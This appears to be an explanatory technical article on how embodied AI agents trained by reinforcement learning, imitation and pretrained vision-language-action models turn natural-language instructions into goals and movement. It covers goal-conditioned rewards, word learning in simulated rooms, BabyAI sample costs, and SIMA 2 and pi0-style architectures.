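# Natural-language instructions as the goals of embodied reinforcement learning agents

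## What does it mean to give an agent its goal in words?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body, such as a robot arm or a character in a simulated 3D world. It perceives its surroundings, changes them, and then has to deal with the result. Many of these agents take instructions in ordinary language. A person types "put the red cup in the sink", and a single neural network has to turn that sentence, or any other the person might have typed, into movement. The designers intend the sentence to be the agent's goal. "Goal" has a fairly exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that much of this work comes from.

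### From one reward to many goals

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step *t* it receives an observation *o* (a camera image, say, plus the angles of its joints) and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s*, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. The state is how things really stand, including the cup hidden behind the kettle; the observation is only what reaches the sensors. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

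return = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

In the classical set-up, an agent has one reward function and therefore one task. An arm that has learned to stack bricks can't be asked to do anything else. Writing the reward is also laborious. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions a brick-stacking system whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that its engineers had to weigh against each other.

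In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the goal is a variable. The reward R(s, g) depends on the state *s* and the goal *g*, and the policy π(a | o, g) gives the probability of action *a* given the observation *o* and *g*. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Kaelbling's 1993 work. Horde, a 2011 architecture, kept a separate estimate of future return for each goal. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues replaced these estimates with one network that took the goal as an input and generalised to goals it had not been trained on.

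In a simulated pushing task from Andrychowicz and colleagues, the goal *g* is three coordinates, and it counts as achieved when the box lies within a small distance ε of them. The agent receives −1 at every step until then. An untrained arm almost never gets the box there, so it receives only −1s and learns very little. The researchers therefore stored each episode a second time with the box's final position as the goal, which made the episode a success. This relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the box slides. On a toy problem, flipping *n* bits until they match a target pattern, a standard algorithm handled up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

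This trick requires that, for any final state, we can name a goal which that state satisfies. With coordinates, that goal is simply the position of the box. With sentences, a person or a program has to describe the final scene truthfully. The reward is no longer a simple calculation either, because "by the sink" has no ε. Either a programmer has to choose one, or a learned reward model has to classify whether the state satisfies the sentence.

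### What a sentence changes

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code that the policy receives, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The simplest code is a task number, which selects one of a fixed set of reward functions, so an engineer has to write a new function for each new task. Coordinates and goal images allow any reachable state to be a target, because the reward is based on the distance between the current state and the target. But they are also very specific, so a photograph of a cup by the sink also fixes the position of a dishcloth in the picture.

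A goal stated in words is a constraint that many states can satisfy. Colas and colleagues give the example of finding "a red object or a wooden one", which no single set of coordinates could express. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) notes that language is attractive because its goals are both abstract and combinatorial. Twenty nouns for objects and ten for places already give two hundred goals of the form "put the X by the Y", and colours, relations and sequences multiply that number. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reported that an agent rewarded for carrying out written instructions could act on word combinations it had never met in training. Language is also easier for people to use. Most people can say that they want the kitchen tidied, but few can write a reward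 function for it or have a photograph of how it will look afterwards.

None of this guarantees that the trained agent will learn the combinatorial structure of the language. The grammar can express two hundred goals, but experiments are needed to find out how many of them the policy can distinguish.

The abstraction also makes the goal vague. "By the sink" covers the left side and the right, the cup upright or upside down, and the cup safely back on the counter or hanging over the edge. The instruction specifies almost nothing about how to do the task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, separate "What-level" instructions, which specify the task, from "How-level" instructions, which specify the way to carry it out. Adding more words may not fix the vagueness, since How-level instructions lowered task success in their tests of current vision-language-action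 models (robot policies built on pretrained image-and-text models).

An agent can also receive language that doesn't set its goal. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, call a problem language-conditional when language is part of the task itself, as with an instruction, and language-assisted when the text only makes the task easier to learn. In their examples from a platform game, "Go down the ladder and walk right immediately" is an instruction, while the note that a key opens a door of its own colour is information. An agent without the note faces the same task but has to learn from experience how keys work. Luketina and colleagues use "instruction" broadly, for descriptions of actions or whole policies as well as end states, and they acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

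The distinction describes how people set up the problem, and a trained policy may not reflect it. If a training kitchen only ever contains one task, the instruction is formally the goal, but the policy can get full reward without using it. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for instruction following in robot policies, starts from the problem that language becomes redundant when a scene allows only one valid task.

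### Bodies, demonstrations and predictions

Agents are easier to train and test in simulated worlds than on physical robots. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent trained to follow instructions in commercial video games and research environments, where it sees the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse as a human player would. Mistakes in simulation do no physical damage, and an experimenter can restore a saved scene and change only the instruction. Robots have to deal with friction and can break things, and collecting their data is slow. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), Google spent 17 months gathering the data for its 2023 RT-2 model, building three test kitchens and having people steer 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks.

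Those recordings were for imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Many current agents learn mostly this way, and some also use reinforcement learning. Human play makes up most of SIMA 2's training data by volume. The team separately shows the agent improving from its own attempts at tasks, with other models setting the tasks and scoring the results.

Pure imitation removes R(s, g) from training, so the agent gets no reward for moving the cup to the sink. The policy learns what "by the sink" means only from the motions that accompanied those words in the recordings. If every recording in a given kitchen shows the same task, the policy can copy the motions without using the words. The formal definition of a goal still describes what the designers want from an imitation-trained agent, but nothing in training checks whether the agent achieves it.

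A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to output actions. RT-2 was the first model to be called a VLA. Lee describes how it received a camera image and a prompt asking what the robot should do to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", then output a string of numbers that set the gripper's next position, angle and opening. This repeated with the same prompt and a new image, perhaps dozens of times for one task. The robot moved the can toward Swift's photograph. The model had learned the motion from robot data collected in kitchens, but that data didn't include Swift, whose face it had learned from the internet.

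*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes world-action models, or WAMs, from VLAs by their outputs. Given *o* and the instruction *l*, a VLA produces actions, while a WAM produces actions and future observations together. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes the predicted video as a depiction of the anticipated behaviour, which the actions are then supposed to bring about. Zhang and colleagues define a WAM by a coupling between prediction and action while the policy is running, but researchers also apply the name to Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video in training and skips the explicit prediction once deployed. Defining a WAM as a policy trained to predict both how the scene will change and which actions to take covers both uses of the name.

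### Four things that pass for the goal

Colas and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology in which a goal is a representation of something in the future that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. In the formalism of goal-conditioned learning, an agent given a goal has both the representation and the commitment by definition. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), for instance, treats the goal drawn at the start of an episode as what the agent intended to achieve. This is harmless as notation, but as a description of a trained network it is an assumption that can be false.

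Suppose Ana is clearing up after breakfast and tells a kitchen robot, "Put the cup by the sink." "The goal" could mean at least four things here.

The *sentence* is those six words. Ana's *intent* is what she wants, including the conditions she didn't state. She means the used cup, not the clean one on the shelf. It still has coffee in it, so it should stay upright and not pass over her open laptop. She doesn't mention any of this because another person wouldn't need to be told.

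The *represented goal* is the information about the instruction that an investigator can find in the agent's internal activations or in text the agent writes to itself before acting. Investigators usually examine activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from them, such as which object the instruction named. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it.

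The *enacted goal* is the goal that best describes what the agent does, regardless of what anyone told it. We infer it from behaviour, and one episode is seldom enough to identify it. If the robot carries the cup to the sink, its behaviour fits "put the cup by the sink" and "put the nearest object by the sink" equally well, and it also fits "do what people usually did in this kitchen". To tell these goals apart, someone has to move the objects or change the instruction.

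Each link between the four can fail while the others hold. For example, Ana's sentence may leave out part of what she wants. The robot encodes "cup, by the sink" and puts the cup there, but spills coffee across the keyboard on the way. It followed the sentence correctly, so a more obedient robot would have done the same. The usual automatic test would also miss the spill. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests check whether the objects and the robot end up in the required state, and do not detect drops and collisions along the way.

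Even if the sentence expresses Ana's wish well enough, the agent may encode it wrongly, for example by taking "cup" as "bowl" or "by the sink" as "in the sink". The arm then pursues the wrong goal. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the mistake might be visible there.

An agent can correctly represent the object named in its instruction and still go for a different one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found this pattern in two VLAs and two WAMs. On a simulated tabletop benchmark, they changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, even though simple probes could recover the newly named object from their activations with high accuracy.

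A robot can also pursue the right goal and fail through clumsiness. A plain success rate counts a robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it the same as one that reaches for the plate. Recent benchmarks try to measure the two kinds of failure separately. Guo and colleagues give one score for intent, meaning whether the agent goes for the right object, relation or branch at each stage, and another for execution. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a "grounding rate", which counts contact between the gripper and the named object whether or not the robot finishes the task. These measures are rough proxies. Touching the cup is decent evidence that the robot followed the word "cup", but no evidence that it followed "by the sink".

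Success rates can also overstate how well an agent follows instructions. If the cup is the only thing this robot ever moves in this kitchen, it will put Ana's cup by the sink whatever she says, and the episode will count as an instruction followed.

### Two tests of coherence

Two checks get at the connection between sentence and enacted goal from the outside, with no need to open up the network. Instructions that mean the same should produce the same behaviour. Instructions that mean different things should produce different behaviour in the same scene. Guo and colleagues build their benchmark around this pair, and Valle and colleagues give versions precise enough to automate. Write τ(P, E) for the path of the robot's gripper when it receives prompt P in environment E, and *d* for the distance between two paths. Then, roughly:

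- same meaning ("Pick the apple", "Grab the apple"): d(τ(P₁, E), τ(P₂, E)) ≤ δ
- opposite meaning ("Pick the apple", "Don't pick the apple"): d(τ(P₁, E), τ(P₂, E)) ≥ δ

They use the Fréchet distance. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The first test includes the threshold δ because a robot rarely moves in exactly the same way twice. In the second test, δ sets how large a change has to be to count.

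Neither test is very useful alone. An agent that ignores language passes the first perfectly, since it does the same thing for every sentence. An agent whose behaviour is disrupted by any unfamiliar word will do well on the second. An agent that passes both could still spill Ana's coffee, because both tests compare behaviour with sentences, and the sentence didn't mention the coffee.

Path distance is also a crude measure. Two people could take different routes to put the cup by the sink, and a strict δ would count that as incoherence, so for many purposes it is better to ask whether the two episodes served the same goal. The second test is too easy to pass, because a robot told not to pick the apple could pass by fumbling it in a new way. Jiang and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that changing a valid instruction in a fixed scene should redirect the behaviour toward the new target.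 The robot must be able to carry out the new task in that scene, since otherwise sticking with the old behaviour is little evidence of whether the words had any influence. A different, feasible instruction given in an unchanged scene is called a counterfactual instruction.

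## How can reward alone teach an agent to obey instructions?

Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same can train an agent as well as test it. Suppose a simulated room holds a red ball and a blue ball, and the instruction is "red" in half the episodes and "blue" in the other half. The agent earns +1 for choosing the right ball and −1 for choosing the wrong one. If it ignores the instruction, it picks the right ball half the time and earns nothing on average, so it can only do better by using the instruction to choose. In 2017 several groups used this kind of reward to train agents that started with no knowledge of language. To such an agent, "red" is initially an arbitrary token, and the agent can learn its meaning only from which actions earn reward when the token is present.

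Few robot policies today learn language from reward alone. But these experiments were small enough for researchers to control every word and object the agent encountered, which makes it easier to see what the agent learned from the reward.

### Two objects and one word

Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind placed their agent in rooms built with DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D simulator. Each episode began with an instruction from a program that had access to every object's identity, while the agent saw only pixels. The agent turned and walked until it reached an object, and the program gave it a reward of +1 if the object matched the instruction and −1 if it did not.

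The agent's network had four parts. A convolutional network, then standard for images, turned each frame into numerical features, and a language module turned the instruction into a vector. A mixing module concatenated the two. A recurrent network, which carries memory from one time step to the next, took the result and produced a probability for each possible movement and an estimate *V* of the future return.

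The researchers trained all four parts together with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Leaving out some details, it changes the network's weights θ after a stretch of experience by

Δθ ∝ Σ_t (R_t − V_t) · ∇_θ log π(a_t | o_t, g)

R_t is the return from step *t* onwards, and the gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action a_t more likely. If the return is higher than the predicted value V_t, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action when it sees similar images with the same word, and if the return is lower, it becomes less likely to do so. A single reward at the end of the episode therefore adjusts the vision, the reading of the word, the memory and the walking together, with no indication of which of them was responsible for the result.

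For a vocabulary of 59 words this signal was too weak. With reward alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues then added four auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that the network trains on alongside the main one:

- temporal autoencoding, which predicts the next image from the current image and the chosen action;
- language prediction, which guesses the words of the instruction from what the agent sees;
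- reward prediction, which guesses from recent observations what reward is coming;
- value replay, which practises estimating *V* on stored experience.

The agent trained on all four tasks learned fastest. None of these tasks needs human labels, and they give the agent something to learn from even in an episode that earns no reward. Language prediction works because the object named in the instruction is always somewhere in the room, so the word and the view are correlated whether or not the agent finds the right object.

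Reward alone can sometimes be enough. Hill, Hermann and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Grounded Language Learning Agents*, trained a similar network without the auxiliary objectives, and it did learn words. However, their published curves show the five fastest learners out of 16 hyperparameter settings, so success may have depended a good deal on the settings. In later experiments on single words, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents*, found that adding reward prediction alone sped up learning. They stored the last four observations of each episode, and the network had to predict from those and the instruction word whether the reward had been positive, negative or zero, which in effect meant judging whether the word matched the view. *CAREL* (2024) reports that auxiliary objectives linking language and vision still reduce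 the experience an agent needs on a simpler, two-dimensional benchmark.

### Letting the word act on the image

A network that receives image features concatenated with an instruction vector has to learn how words should influence the way it processes the image. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built that influence into the network's design.

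A convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, each of which is a coarse grid showing where in the image some feature appears. After training, one map might respond to green things and another to pillars. Write x_I[i, j, k] for the value of map *i* at grid position (*j*, *k*), and x_L for the instruction vector. The gated-attention unit passes x_L through a linear layer and a sigmoid function, which squashes each output to between 0 and 1. This gives a vector a_L with one number per map, and the unit multiplies each map by its number:

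M[i, j, k] = a_L[i] · x_I[i, j, k]

For "Go to the green pillar", a well-trained unit would leave the maps for green and for pillars almost unchanged and weaken the others. Chaplot and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the trained gates. One of the 64 numbers was high for instructions about armour and another for instructions about pillars, but no single number represented the word "object", which can refer to anything.

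The researchers tested the gated unit in rooms built on the video game *Doom*, each with one correct object and four wrong ones. They trained the agent on 55 instructions and held back 15 more that combined attributes and objects in new ways. In the easy rooms, where all the objects stood in a line in front of the agent, gating made almost no difference. The gated and concatenating agents both scored 100% on the training instructions, and they scored 81% and 80% on the new ones. In the hard rooms, where the agent might have to turn around and search, the gated agent scored 83% on the training instructions and 73% on the new ones. The concatenating agent scored 24% and 12%, while picking one of the five objects at random would give 20%.

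Concatenation was enough for the agent to learn the same instructions in the easy rooms, but apparently not when reward was rare and the agent also had to learn to search. Gating made one part of that problem easier from the start.

### How a vocabulary grows

In the 2020 experiments, the vocabulary had 56 words: 40 for shapes, ten for colours, and two each for patterns, relative shades and directions. In each episode the agent received one word and two objects, with a reward of +10 for the right object and −10 for the wrong one. The agent learned almost nothing for a long time and then picked up words quickly, much as small children do.

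The agent starts slowly partly because it first has to learn to walk and to tell objects from walls, which has little to do with words. To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of these skills, Hill and colleagues compared an agent that already knew 2 words with one that already knew 20. Both could see and move, yet the second learned new words faster. Hermann and colleagues had already found the same advantage for agents that knew 20 words over those that knew 2 or none. In both of their papers, Hill and colleagues explain that the network specialises. Once its visual features respond to the differences that words tend to mark, a new word has fewer possible meanings.

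The mix of words in training also affects the order in which the agent learns them. When Hill and colleagues gave the agent two words from each class, it learned "blue" and "diagonal-striped" first, and learned category words such as "furniture" after the shape words. When they gave it 40 shape words and 12 colour words, all equally often, it learned every shape word well before the colour words. Colour was easier for this network to detect, but most of its training rewarded attention to shape.

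A curriculum, meaning a sequence of lessons that starts easy, helped too. Hill and colleagues gave one agent 40 shape words from the start. Another began with 2 and moved on to 5, 10 and then 40, advancing each time it averaged 9.8 points out of 10 over a thousand trials. The second agent reached 40 words sooner. Hermann and colleagues found a four-lesson curriculum essential for longer instructions, which required the agent to find the right room as well as the right object. An untrained agent wandering through several rooms rarely reaches the named object, so it gets very little reward to learn from. Once it can recognise a red ball, for example, it only has to learn where to look for one.

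The agent also learned something from reward about how words combine. Hermann and colleagues left about a tenth of the colour–shape pairs out of training, so the agent might know "red" and "pencil" without ever having had to find a red pencil. It could also follow instructions that used these new pairs. This is decent evidence that the agent had learned colour and shape as separate properties, though the test used only familiar words in adjective–noun phrases.

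### How "red" can come to mean "ball"

That separation depends on the training rooms. Suppose that whenever the instruction is "red", the red object is a ball and the other object is a blue box. The agent walks to the red ball and gets +1. It could have followed either of two rules:

- colour rule: on "red", go to the red thing;
- shape rule: on "red", go to the ball.

The rules produce the same path, and therefore the same return, in every room. The update makes the agent more likely to walk towards the object when the word is "red", but that object is both red and round. Neither more episodes of the same kind nor a bigger reward would help.

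Now let the researcher change a fraction *q* of the rooms so that the red object is a box and the other object is a blue ball. The colour rule still earns +1 every time. The shape rule earns +1 in the old rooms and −1 in the new ones, so its average return is

(1 − q)·(+1) + q·(−1) = 1 − 2q

With *q* at 5%, the shape rule earns an average reward of 0.9. The agent now has only a weak reason to drop the rule, which is still right 19 times in 20. With *q* at one half, the rule's average reward is zero and the ambiguity is gone. A test set made in the same way as the original rooms would never reveal the problem, because both rules score 100% on it.

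When the reward is consistent with more than one meaning of a word, the meaning an agent learns can depend on which other words it has learned. Hill and colleagues tested this in 2017 by adapting an experiment on children. They taught agents the made-up word "dax", which always referred to a black pencil, and made sure that the agents never saw anything black or any pencil in another context. Then they gave the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to go to the black fork, so for that agent "dax" meant a colour. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to go to the pencil. The training episodes for "dax" were the same in both cases.

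The colour preference after balanced training probably comes from the network. Hill, Clark and colleagues suggest that colour is directly available in the pixel values, while the network needs several layers to work out shape, so the agent learns to earn reward faster by relying on colour. By the same logic, an agent that has mostly learned shape words, and encounters the word "red" only with balls, could well take "red" to mean "ball".

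Agents have had similar trouble with negation. Hill and colleagues trained an agent on instructions such as "ball" and "not ball", using negation for only half of the words, and then tested negation on the other half. The agent performed just above chance with 12 colour words, but was right about 75% of the time with 40 shape words. They conjecture that it had learned "not ball" as a list of all the other objects it knew, which earns full reward in training but doesn't help it follow "not pencil". Training on more words made the agent more likely to learn the general rule, and later work on similar agents also found that varied experience helps.

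Imitation learning doesn't remove this ambiguity. A demonstrator who walks to the red ball produces a recording that fits both rules just as well.

### What it costs

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, measured how much experience an agent needs to learn to follow instructions. They used a flat grid instead of a 3D world so that they could repeat the training many times. The agent sees the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, encoded as object types and colours rather than pixels. The instructions come from a small artificial subset of English that still allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different sentences, and a program checks whether the agent has done what the sentence required. The agent gets no reward until it completes the whole instruction. It then receives 1 − 0.9·*n*/*n*_max, where *n* is the number of steps it took and *n*_max is the limit, so the reward is larger when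 it finishes in fewer steps.

The platform has 19 levels and a hand-written bot that can supply demonstrations for all of them. For six of the easier levels, the researchers estimated how many demonstrations or reinforcement learning episodes an agent needed to reach 99% success. The ranges are 99% intervals, in thousands.

| Level | Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
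| GoToRedBallGrey | reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
| GoToRedBall | reach the red ball among mixed objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | reach whichever object the instruction names | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | pick up the named object, with phrases like "on your left" | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | put one named object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
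| GoTo | reach the named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

In GoToRedBall the target is always the red ball, so the agent can ignore the instruction. GoToLocal uses the same kind of room and clutter, but the target depends on the instruction. With that change, both training methods needed roughly three times as much training data. Even after a million demonstrations, the agent had not mastered the harder levels. It succeeded 77% of the time on the hardest, BossLevel, where a single instruction can require it to fetch a box, find a key and open a door, and it may first have to unlock another door that the instruction doesn't mention.

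Learning from demonstrations took about two to ten times fewer episodes than learning from reward, which makes sense because a demonstration shows the right action at every step. It still took far more demonstrations than a human teacher could reasonably give. At half a minute each, 245,000 demonstrations of putting one object next to another would take a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning from people would require at least a thousandfold improvement, which would reduce those 2,000 hours to two.

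Training on an easier task first didn't reliably reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needed. Starting on GoToLocal cut the number for PickupLoc from 204,000–241,000 to 71,000–89,000, but starting on a maze with a single object to find raised the number for GoTo from 341,000–409,000 to 444,000–602,000. The researchers found this increase counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that an agent can solve the single-object maze without reading the instruction, so long practice there may teach it to explore without giving it a reason to use the words.

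Better networks helped somewhat. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) changed how the network processed the grid, which cut the reinforcement learning episodes needed for PutNextLocal from about 2,984,000 to 1,009,000. With a million demonstrations, the final design raised success on BossLevel to 90.4%, although that comparison used only one trained agent per level. Results were mixed with the small numbers of demonstrations that a human teacher could provide. With 5,000 demonstrations, the new design raised success on GoToLocal from 73% to 84% but lowered it on PutNextLocal from 22% to 13%.

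Imitation doesn't always outperform reinforcement learning. In the hard *Doom* rooms, the best imitation-trained agent of Chaplot and colleagues reached only 36% on the training instructions, against 83% for reinforcement learning. They attributed this to the need for exploration, but their set-up also put imitation at a disadvantage. The demonstrator was a program that read the target's position from the game and turned straight towards it, even when the learner couldn't see the target, so the recordings never showed a search. The reinforcement learning agent also had a recurrent memory, which the imitation agents lacked. The BabyAI bot keeps track of which squares it has seen and explores when it needs to, which makes its demonstrations more useful.

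### Why the field moved to demonstrations and pretrained models

These episode counts come from simulated worlds, where episodes are easy to run and a program can always check whether the agent succeeded. With a real robot, two million attempts at putting one object next to another would wear out many arms, and no program in Ana's kitchen can check whether the cup is by the sink. Somebody has to judge each attempt or train a reward model to do it.

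Recordings of people avoid much of this, because they contain competent behaviour from the first example and don't require anyone to write a reward function. DeepMind's work moved in this direction within a few years of the word-learning experiments. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes agents that learned largely by imitating people who talked and acted together in a simulated playroom. It argues that imitation gives an agent its initial competence, but acknowledges that imitation doesn't distinguish human skill from human error. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) proposed using imitation first and reward afterwards, but left the reward-based stage for future work. People are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already behaves sensibly, so later reinforcement learning should need less of their time.

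An agent trained only on demonstrations still has to learn every word from them. The BabyAI agents needed well over a hundred thousand demonstrations to learn to reach balls, boxes and keys in six colours, and they still would not know what a mug was. A model pretrained on images and text from the internet already connects the word "mug" with pictures of many different mugs in many settings, just as RT-2's pretraining had already covered Taylor Swift's face.

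## How do agents built on pretrained models turn a sentence into movement?

A pretrained model may recognise a mug but still be unable to move a hand towards it. *SIMA 2* (2025) measured this gap by giving two unmodified Gemini models instructions and screen images from ten virtual worlds and prompting them to respond with keyboard and mouse commands. Despite considerable work on the prompts, the smaller model, Flash-Lite, succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one, Pro, on 7.0%.

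Developers have several ways to turn a sentence into movement, which differ in where the sentence enters the network and how much processing lies between it and the motors.

### From a sentence to keystrokes

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2. When a user typed an instruction such as "go to the campfire", a text encoder turned it into vectors. Two pretrained vision models, one trained to match details of images with text and the other to predict video, did the same for the picture on the screen. Transformer networks then combined these vectors with a memory of earlier steps through attention, an operation that lets one set of vectors take in relevant information from another. Finally, a policy network produced the next eight keyboard-and-mouse actions.

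SIMA 1 learned by imitating human players, with an extra objective of predicting when the task was complete. Its vision was partly pretrained on internet-scale data, but its text encoder was trained from scratch, so the agent could learn words only from its gameplay data. Most of its instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out.

The team also strengthened the influence of the sentence while the agent was running, with a method called classifier-free guidance that comes from image generation. The agent scores every possible action twice, with and without the sentence, and exaggerates the difference:

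π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ · (π(image, language) − π(image, ·))

Here π stands for the raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities. If "walk forward" scores 1.2 with the sentence and 0.7 without it, then with λ = 2 the new score is 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2. If the sentence doesn't affect an action's score, guidance leaves that score unchanged, so it can't help an agent that has learned to ignore its instructions.

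SIMA 2 replaces most of this machinery with one fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite model. "Go to the campfire" enters the prompt as text, alongside recent video frames and the model's earlier output. The model responds with text in a fixed format, which a simple program parses into key presses, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The response can also include a reply to the user or a line of reasoning. The same network therefore reads the sentence and chooses the keys, and it had learned a great deal of language before it was trained on gameplay.

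The team first fine-tunes the model to imitate human players, then trains it with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. They mixed ordinary pretraining data into the gameplay data to preserve Gemini's other abilities, which partly worked. After the imitation stage, the model's score fell by 4.0% on a coding benchmark, 16.3% on a science benchmark and 25.5% on a mathematics benchmark, relative to the original model. The team calls these drops minor. That seems generous for mathematics, though other researchers have seen training on actions alone eliminate a model's ability to converse.

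### Where the training sentences come from

The team collected most of SIMA 2's gameplay recordings in two ways. In the first, one person plays freely and afterwards describes the recording, matching each description to particular frames. In the second, a "Setter" watches the game and gives live instructions to a "Solver", who controls the character.

Both methods can produce the same video with the same label, but the words cause the behaviour in only one of them. In the first, a player might wander along a beach, notice smoke, walk over to a campfire, and later label that stretch "go to the campfire". The label is accurate, but it had no effect on the walk because the player wrote it afterwards. In the second, a Setter says "go to the campfire" and the Solver goes there, but would have gone somewhere else if the Setter had said "go to the boat".

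Labelling recordings in hindsight affects what instructions come to mean to a policy that learns by imitation. As in the relabelling trick of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the description always fits the outcome, but it may not fit the start of the recording, before the player had a campfire in mind. A policy trained on many such recordings learns to move like people who ended up at campfires, including some who were first heading elsewhere.

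The Setters' instructions have a weakness too, because Setters see the same screen as Solvers and tend to ask for things that make sense there. If they nearly always ask for wood when the character is standing in front of a tree, the policy can learn to chop without using the instruction.

The team cut most of the recordings into "spans", each with one instruction, and used Gemini models to add more labels. They also made a smaller set of what they call bridge data, because gameplay recordings contain no reasoning and little conversation. They picked high-quality examples in which the player had completed an instruction, and had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue consistent with what was on the screen and what the player did next. Some examples include stretches of doing nothing, so that the agent learns to stay still once it has finished.

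The reasoning in the bridge data, like the free-play labels, was written after the behaviour. It gives plausible reasons for the player's actions, but the player may have had different ones. Fine-tuning on this data teaches the model to write such reasons before acting, so at run time the text can influence the keystrokes.

### From a sentence to a robot arm

RT-2 had already used much the same approach on a robot in 2023. It represented each number in a gripper command as a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so it could be fine-tuned exactly as a language model is. But it was slow. The newsletter Understanding Robots reported in October 2026 that the largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands per second.

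Many later VLAs produce movement with a separate, smaller network called an action expert. *π0.5* (2025) describes one such model, which was built by the company Physical Intelligence and is now widely used, according to the newsletter Construction Physics. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", the model feeds the words and camera images into its backbone, a pretrained vision-language model. The action expert attends to the backbone's internal vectors and outputs the next 50 actions together. Information flows only from the backbone to the expert.

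The instruction can therefore affect the motors only through the information the expert takes from the backbone. In the earlier model that *π0* (2024) describes, the expert had 300 million of the 3.3 billion parameters. It was trained from scratch, so it had learned nothing about cups or sinks beforehand and had to learn from robot data which parts of the backbone's output matter for movement. Because the expert is small, π0 needs only 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement.

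The expert learns by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into realistic samples. Let A be the recorded chunk of actions, ε random noise of the same size, and τ a number between 0 and 1. In training, the computer blends the two,

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

and the network v_θ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real actions, given the blend, the observation *o* and the instruction *l*. It does so by minimising the average squared error:

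L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(A^τ, τ, o, l) − (A − ε) ‖²

To act, the robot starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes small steps in the predicted direction until τ = 1.

For example, one number in the chunk might record that the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, and the noise for that number might be −2. At τ = 0.25, the blend is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−2) = −0.5, and the correct direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. Moving at that rate for the remaining 0.75 brings −0.5 to 4, the recorded action.

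Generating actions from noise is useful when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose half the demonstrators passed a kettle on the left (−4) and half on the right (+4). A network trained with squared error to predict the action directly would output their average, 0, and the robot would hit the kettle. A flow-matching network can map some noise samples to −4 and others to +4. Nvidia's GR00T models also combine a vision-language model with a flow-matching action module.

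The same flexibility can hide a failure to use language. Suppose the scene contains two cups instead of a kettle, and the recordings show people picking up either one, depending on the instruction. If the network hasn't learned to use *l*, the random noise will determine which cup the robot picks up, but the movement will look just as smooth and purposeful as if the robot had understood the instruction. The loss penalises this failure only if the recordings contain both choices in similar scenes, because only then would using *l* make the predictions more accurate.

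### Predicting the video as well

World-action models usually start from a pretrained video generator, which can already produce video to match a text prompt. The model therefore treats "Put the cup in the sink" as a description of what the camera should show next. Video generators are an attractive starting point because they have learned a good deal about how things move. *ZimaBlue* (2026) credits DreamZero, a world-action model adapted from such a generator, with showing that this knowledge can help with unfamiliar tasks and robot bodies.

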